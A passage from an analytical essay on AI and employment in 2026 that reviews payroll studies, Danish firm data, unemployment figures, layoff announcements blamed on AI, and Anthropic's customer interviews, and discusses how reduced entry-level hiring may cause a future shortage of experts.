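The study of ADP data found no sign that employers had cut base pay instead of cutting hiring. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), from the investment firm Apollo, found the reverse, with slower real wage growth in exposed occupations and no detectable effect on employment. It compared whole occupations, though, and workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of ADP's sample, so an average over all ages could easily hide a fall in their employment.

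### Firms that adopt AI

An exposure score measures what AI could do, but a firm in an exposed industry may not use AI at all. Denmark has unusually good records of which firms use it. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, used an official survey to identify firms that first reported using AI in 2023, then followed their staff through monthly wage records. They projected each firm's employment from its own growth in 2021 and 2022 and measured how far actual employment fell short of the projection.

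By late 2025, employment at firms that had adopted AI was about 11% further below its projected level than at similar firms without AI. All of the difference came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, where the shortfall was about 15%. Adopters' employment was 25% below trend in exposed occupations, compared with 7% in other occupations. Here too, firms had hired less rather than dismissed more, and wages hadn't changed.

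Firms choose whether to adopt AI, so slower hiring at those that do may have another cause. A small firm's owner trying to keep costs down might buy an AI tool and freeze hiring as part of the same plan. Two years is also a short basis for projecting the next three, especially just after a pandemic. If future adopters were growing unusually fast in 2021 and 2022, they would probably have slowed down even without AI.

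Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would hardly affect total employment in Denmark, because the adopters that fell behind employ too few people. Industries exposed to AI lost jobs, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of that loss to firms adopting AI.

*We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs* (Kharazian, 2026), a study of more than 21,000 American firms, reports that firms spending heavily on AI increased their headcount by 10% over the next two years, and their entry-level headcount by 12%. Firms that spent less on AI showed no significant change. The spending data come from Ramp, a business payments company that employs Kharazian.

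The heavy spenders are not typical firms, however. Firms that adopted AI were already growing faster than others and were more likely to have venture capital funding. A start-up that has just raised $20 million will probably use the money to buy AI tools and hire people, whether or not the tools create any jobs. The title claims far more than that comparison can support, but the study is still good evidence that a firm can use a lot of AI and keep hiring beginners.

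### Unemployment

If employers were replacing people with AI on a large scale, unemployment should be rising faster in exposed occupations than in others. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that unemployment had not risen any faster among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate than among workers in less exposed jobs (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*). He and Maxim Massenkoff had published a paper with a similar result in March, according to TechInformed.

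McCrory doesn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably by mid-2027. His chief executive, Amodei, has been much gloomier. In May 2025, Amodei said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Just over a year later, in June 2026, the US rate was 4.2%, without any sign of such a rise, but the forecast runs until 2030.

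McCrory's result is compatible with the payroll evidence, and he notes that hiring of young people in exposed jobs has slowed. Official US statistics classify unemployed people by their last job. A graduate who has never had an office job therefore doesn't count as an unemployed office worker, and one who takes a job in a shop or stays at university doesn't count as unemployed. This makes the measure much better at detecting dismissals than reduced hiring.

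### Layoffs that firms blame on AI

Firms sometimes say they are cutting jobs because of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor examined several such announcements and found other causes. When the payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made smaller teams possible. But Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Snap, the owner of Snapchat, also cited AI when it cut about 1,000 jobs in April. But an activist investor had been demanding savings, and 150 of the cuts were in Snap's augmented reality division, whereas cuts caused by AI would be expected to affect programmers throughout the company. When Intuit cut 3,000 jobs in May, the press linked the cuts to AI, but the chief executive denied the link.

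In one survey, 59% of US hiring managers admitted emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounds better than citing financial trouble. This makes companies' announcements a poor way to count jobs lost to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives, in which 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of what AI would do, and only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use. They take this as a sign that executives believe exaggerated stories about AI. They may well be right, but someone dismissed because the boss expects too much of AI has still lost a job because of it, even before AI has taken over the work.

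Expectations also exceeded results in two McKinsey surveys cited in *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026). In the first, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. In the next, 14% said it had.

Since March 2025, the notice that firms in New York must file with the state before large layoffs has included a box to tick if AI was a cause. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, and none ticked the box. By late May 2026, only the coffee company Nespresso had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 workers laid off, or 0.2%.

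New York relies on firms to say whether AI was a reason for a layoff, and they have little to gain from reporting it. Citing AI can make a layoff look like progress to investors, but reporting it to the state invites bad publicity and awkward questions. A manager may also not know whether AI was the reason if sales were falling at the same time. The state's figure is therefore probably too low. But even if it included only one in ten affected workers, the true share would be about 2%, so a large number of unreported AI layoffs in New York is unlikely.

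The box can't measure hiring. The firm in the earlier example, which cut its new hires from 20 to 2, would have had no layoffs to report.

### What Anthropic's customers described

Two-thirds of the 58 companies in Anthropic's *Working with AI* interviews said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described dismissing someone because AI had eliminated the position. Neely (2026) explains in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* that most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would once have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned.

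One company, like the invented firm of document reviewers, introduced an agent to help approve documents, hoping to double each reviewer's output. It also cut its planned hiring for the next year by more than 90%. The plan may have been optimistic. According to *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (发现明日产品的, 2026), some reviewers could finish a document in two minutes while others still took more than ten, and managers were considering gift cards as an incentive.

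Contractors fared worse than employees. Nine companies had cut outsourced work such as programming and customer service, and one financial firm had dropped more than 100 overseas data and software workers. As with freelancers, the client records no layoff when contractors lose the work.

Interviewees could identify the gains from many of their uses of AI. Of these uses, 55% increased the company's output, 19% cut its costs and 7% directly benefited employees. These figures don't show that companies are using AI to grow rather than to replace people, because a company can double its sales without hiring the people it would otherwise have hired. The percentages also count uses rather than money, so one project that replaced 100 contractors counts the same as one that improved some slides.

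Faisal (2026) points out in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that all 58 companies were customers of Anthropic, which chose them for variety and not to represent the economy. Companies that tried AI and gave up wouldn't be customers any more, so the two-thirds figure is probably higher than it would be among companies in general. Interviewees may also have played down layoffs when talking to their supplier, even anonymously. The interviews are better evidence of how companies reduce hiring than of how many do, and their account of how it happens matches the payroll records.

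### How beginners learn if AI does the simple work

Employers have traditionally given simple tasks to beginners, who learn by doing them. One of the 58 companies decided it no longer needed junior analysts because its executives could use AI to query its database themselves. Neely objects that junior analysts learn what to question by writing those queries and defending the results. The executives get their numbers sooner this way, but in ten years the company may have nobody who can tell when a number is wrong.

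The jobs that remain may be harder for beginners to get. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds with 'seniorization'*, reports that employers are asking for so much more in entry-level roles that entry-level workers can't get them. Wilmers and colleagues found that juniors had become a smaller share of technical hires at Anthropic. At the Danish firms that adopted AI, the number of employees with less than two years' service was about 24% below trend.

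Any shortage of experts would take years to appear. Suppose it takes eight years for a beginner to learn to direct a complex project, and employers hire 19% fewer beginners from 2026. The supply of new experts wouldn't fall until 2034. If employers then noticed the shortage and hired more beginners, those beginners wouldn't become experts until 2042. Each firm also has little incentive to prevent the shortage by training beginners, because competitors can hire them away.

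No study has yet measured such a shortage. It remains a forecast, because the evidence so far covers only how many beginners find work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers fell in occupations that rely on knowledge people can write down, while employment of experienced workers grew faster in those that rely on knowledge gained through practice. If that continues, experience will become more valuable and fewer people will have the chance to gain it.

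The best counter-argument is that beginners can learn in other ways. One law firm in Anthropic's interviews found that AI could write first drafts of some legal documents, which used to be junior lawyers' work. The firm now has junior and senior lawyers review and correct the drafts together. Juniors see more documents this way and hear a senior lawyer's objections to each one, which might teach them more than writing drafts alone. They could also learn less, like the consultants who handed their whole memo to GPT-4 and learned neither the business nor the tool. The method also takes up senior lawyers' time.

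Some simple work teaches people little. A junior copywriter probably learns a lot from writing the first twenty captions but very little from the next 500. People may also need less practice to direct a tool than to do the work by hand, since intermediate users of Claude Code succeeded almost as often as experts.

Finally, AI might be able to direct complex projects itself by 2034, in which case a shortage of experts would matter much less. An employer who stops training people is in effect betting on this, and the decision will be slow to reverse if the bet fails. The bakery's owner faces no such risk with the weekly posts, because judging a caption about rye bread doesn't take eight years of practice. But the chain's ordering system needs someone who has seen such systems fail, and that person probably started out fixing small bugs that an agent would now fix.
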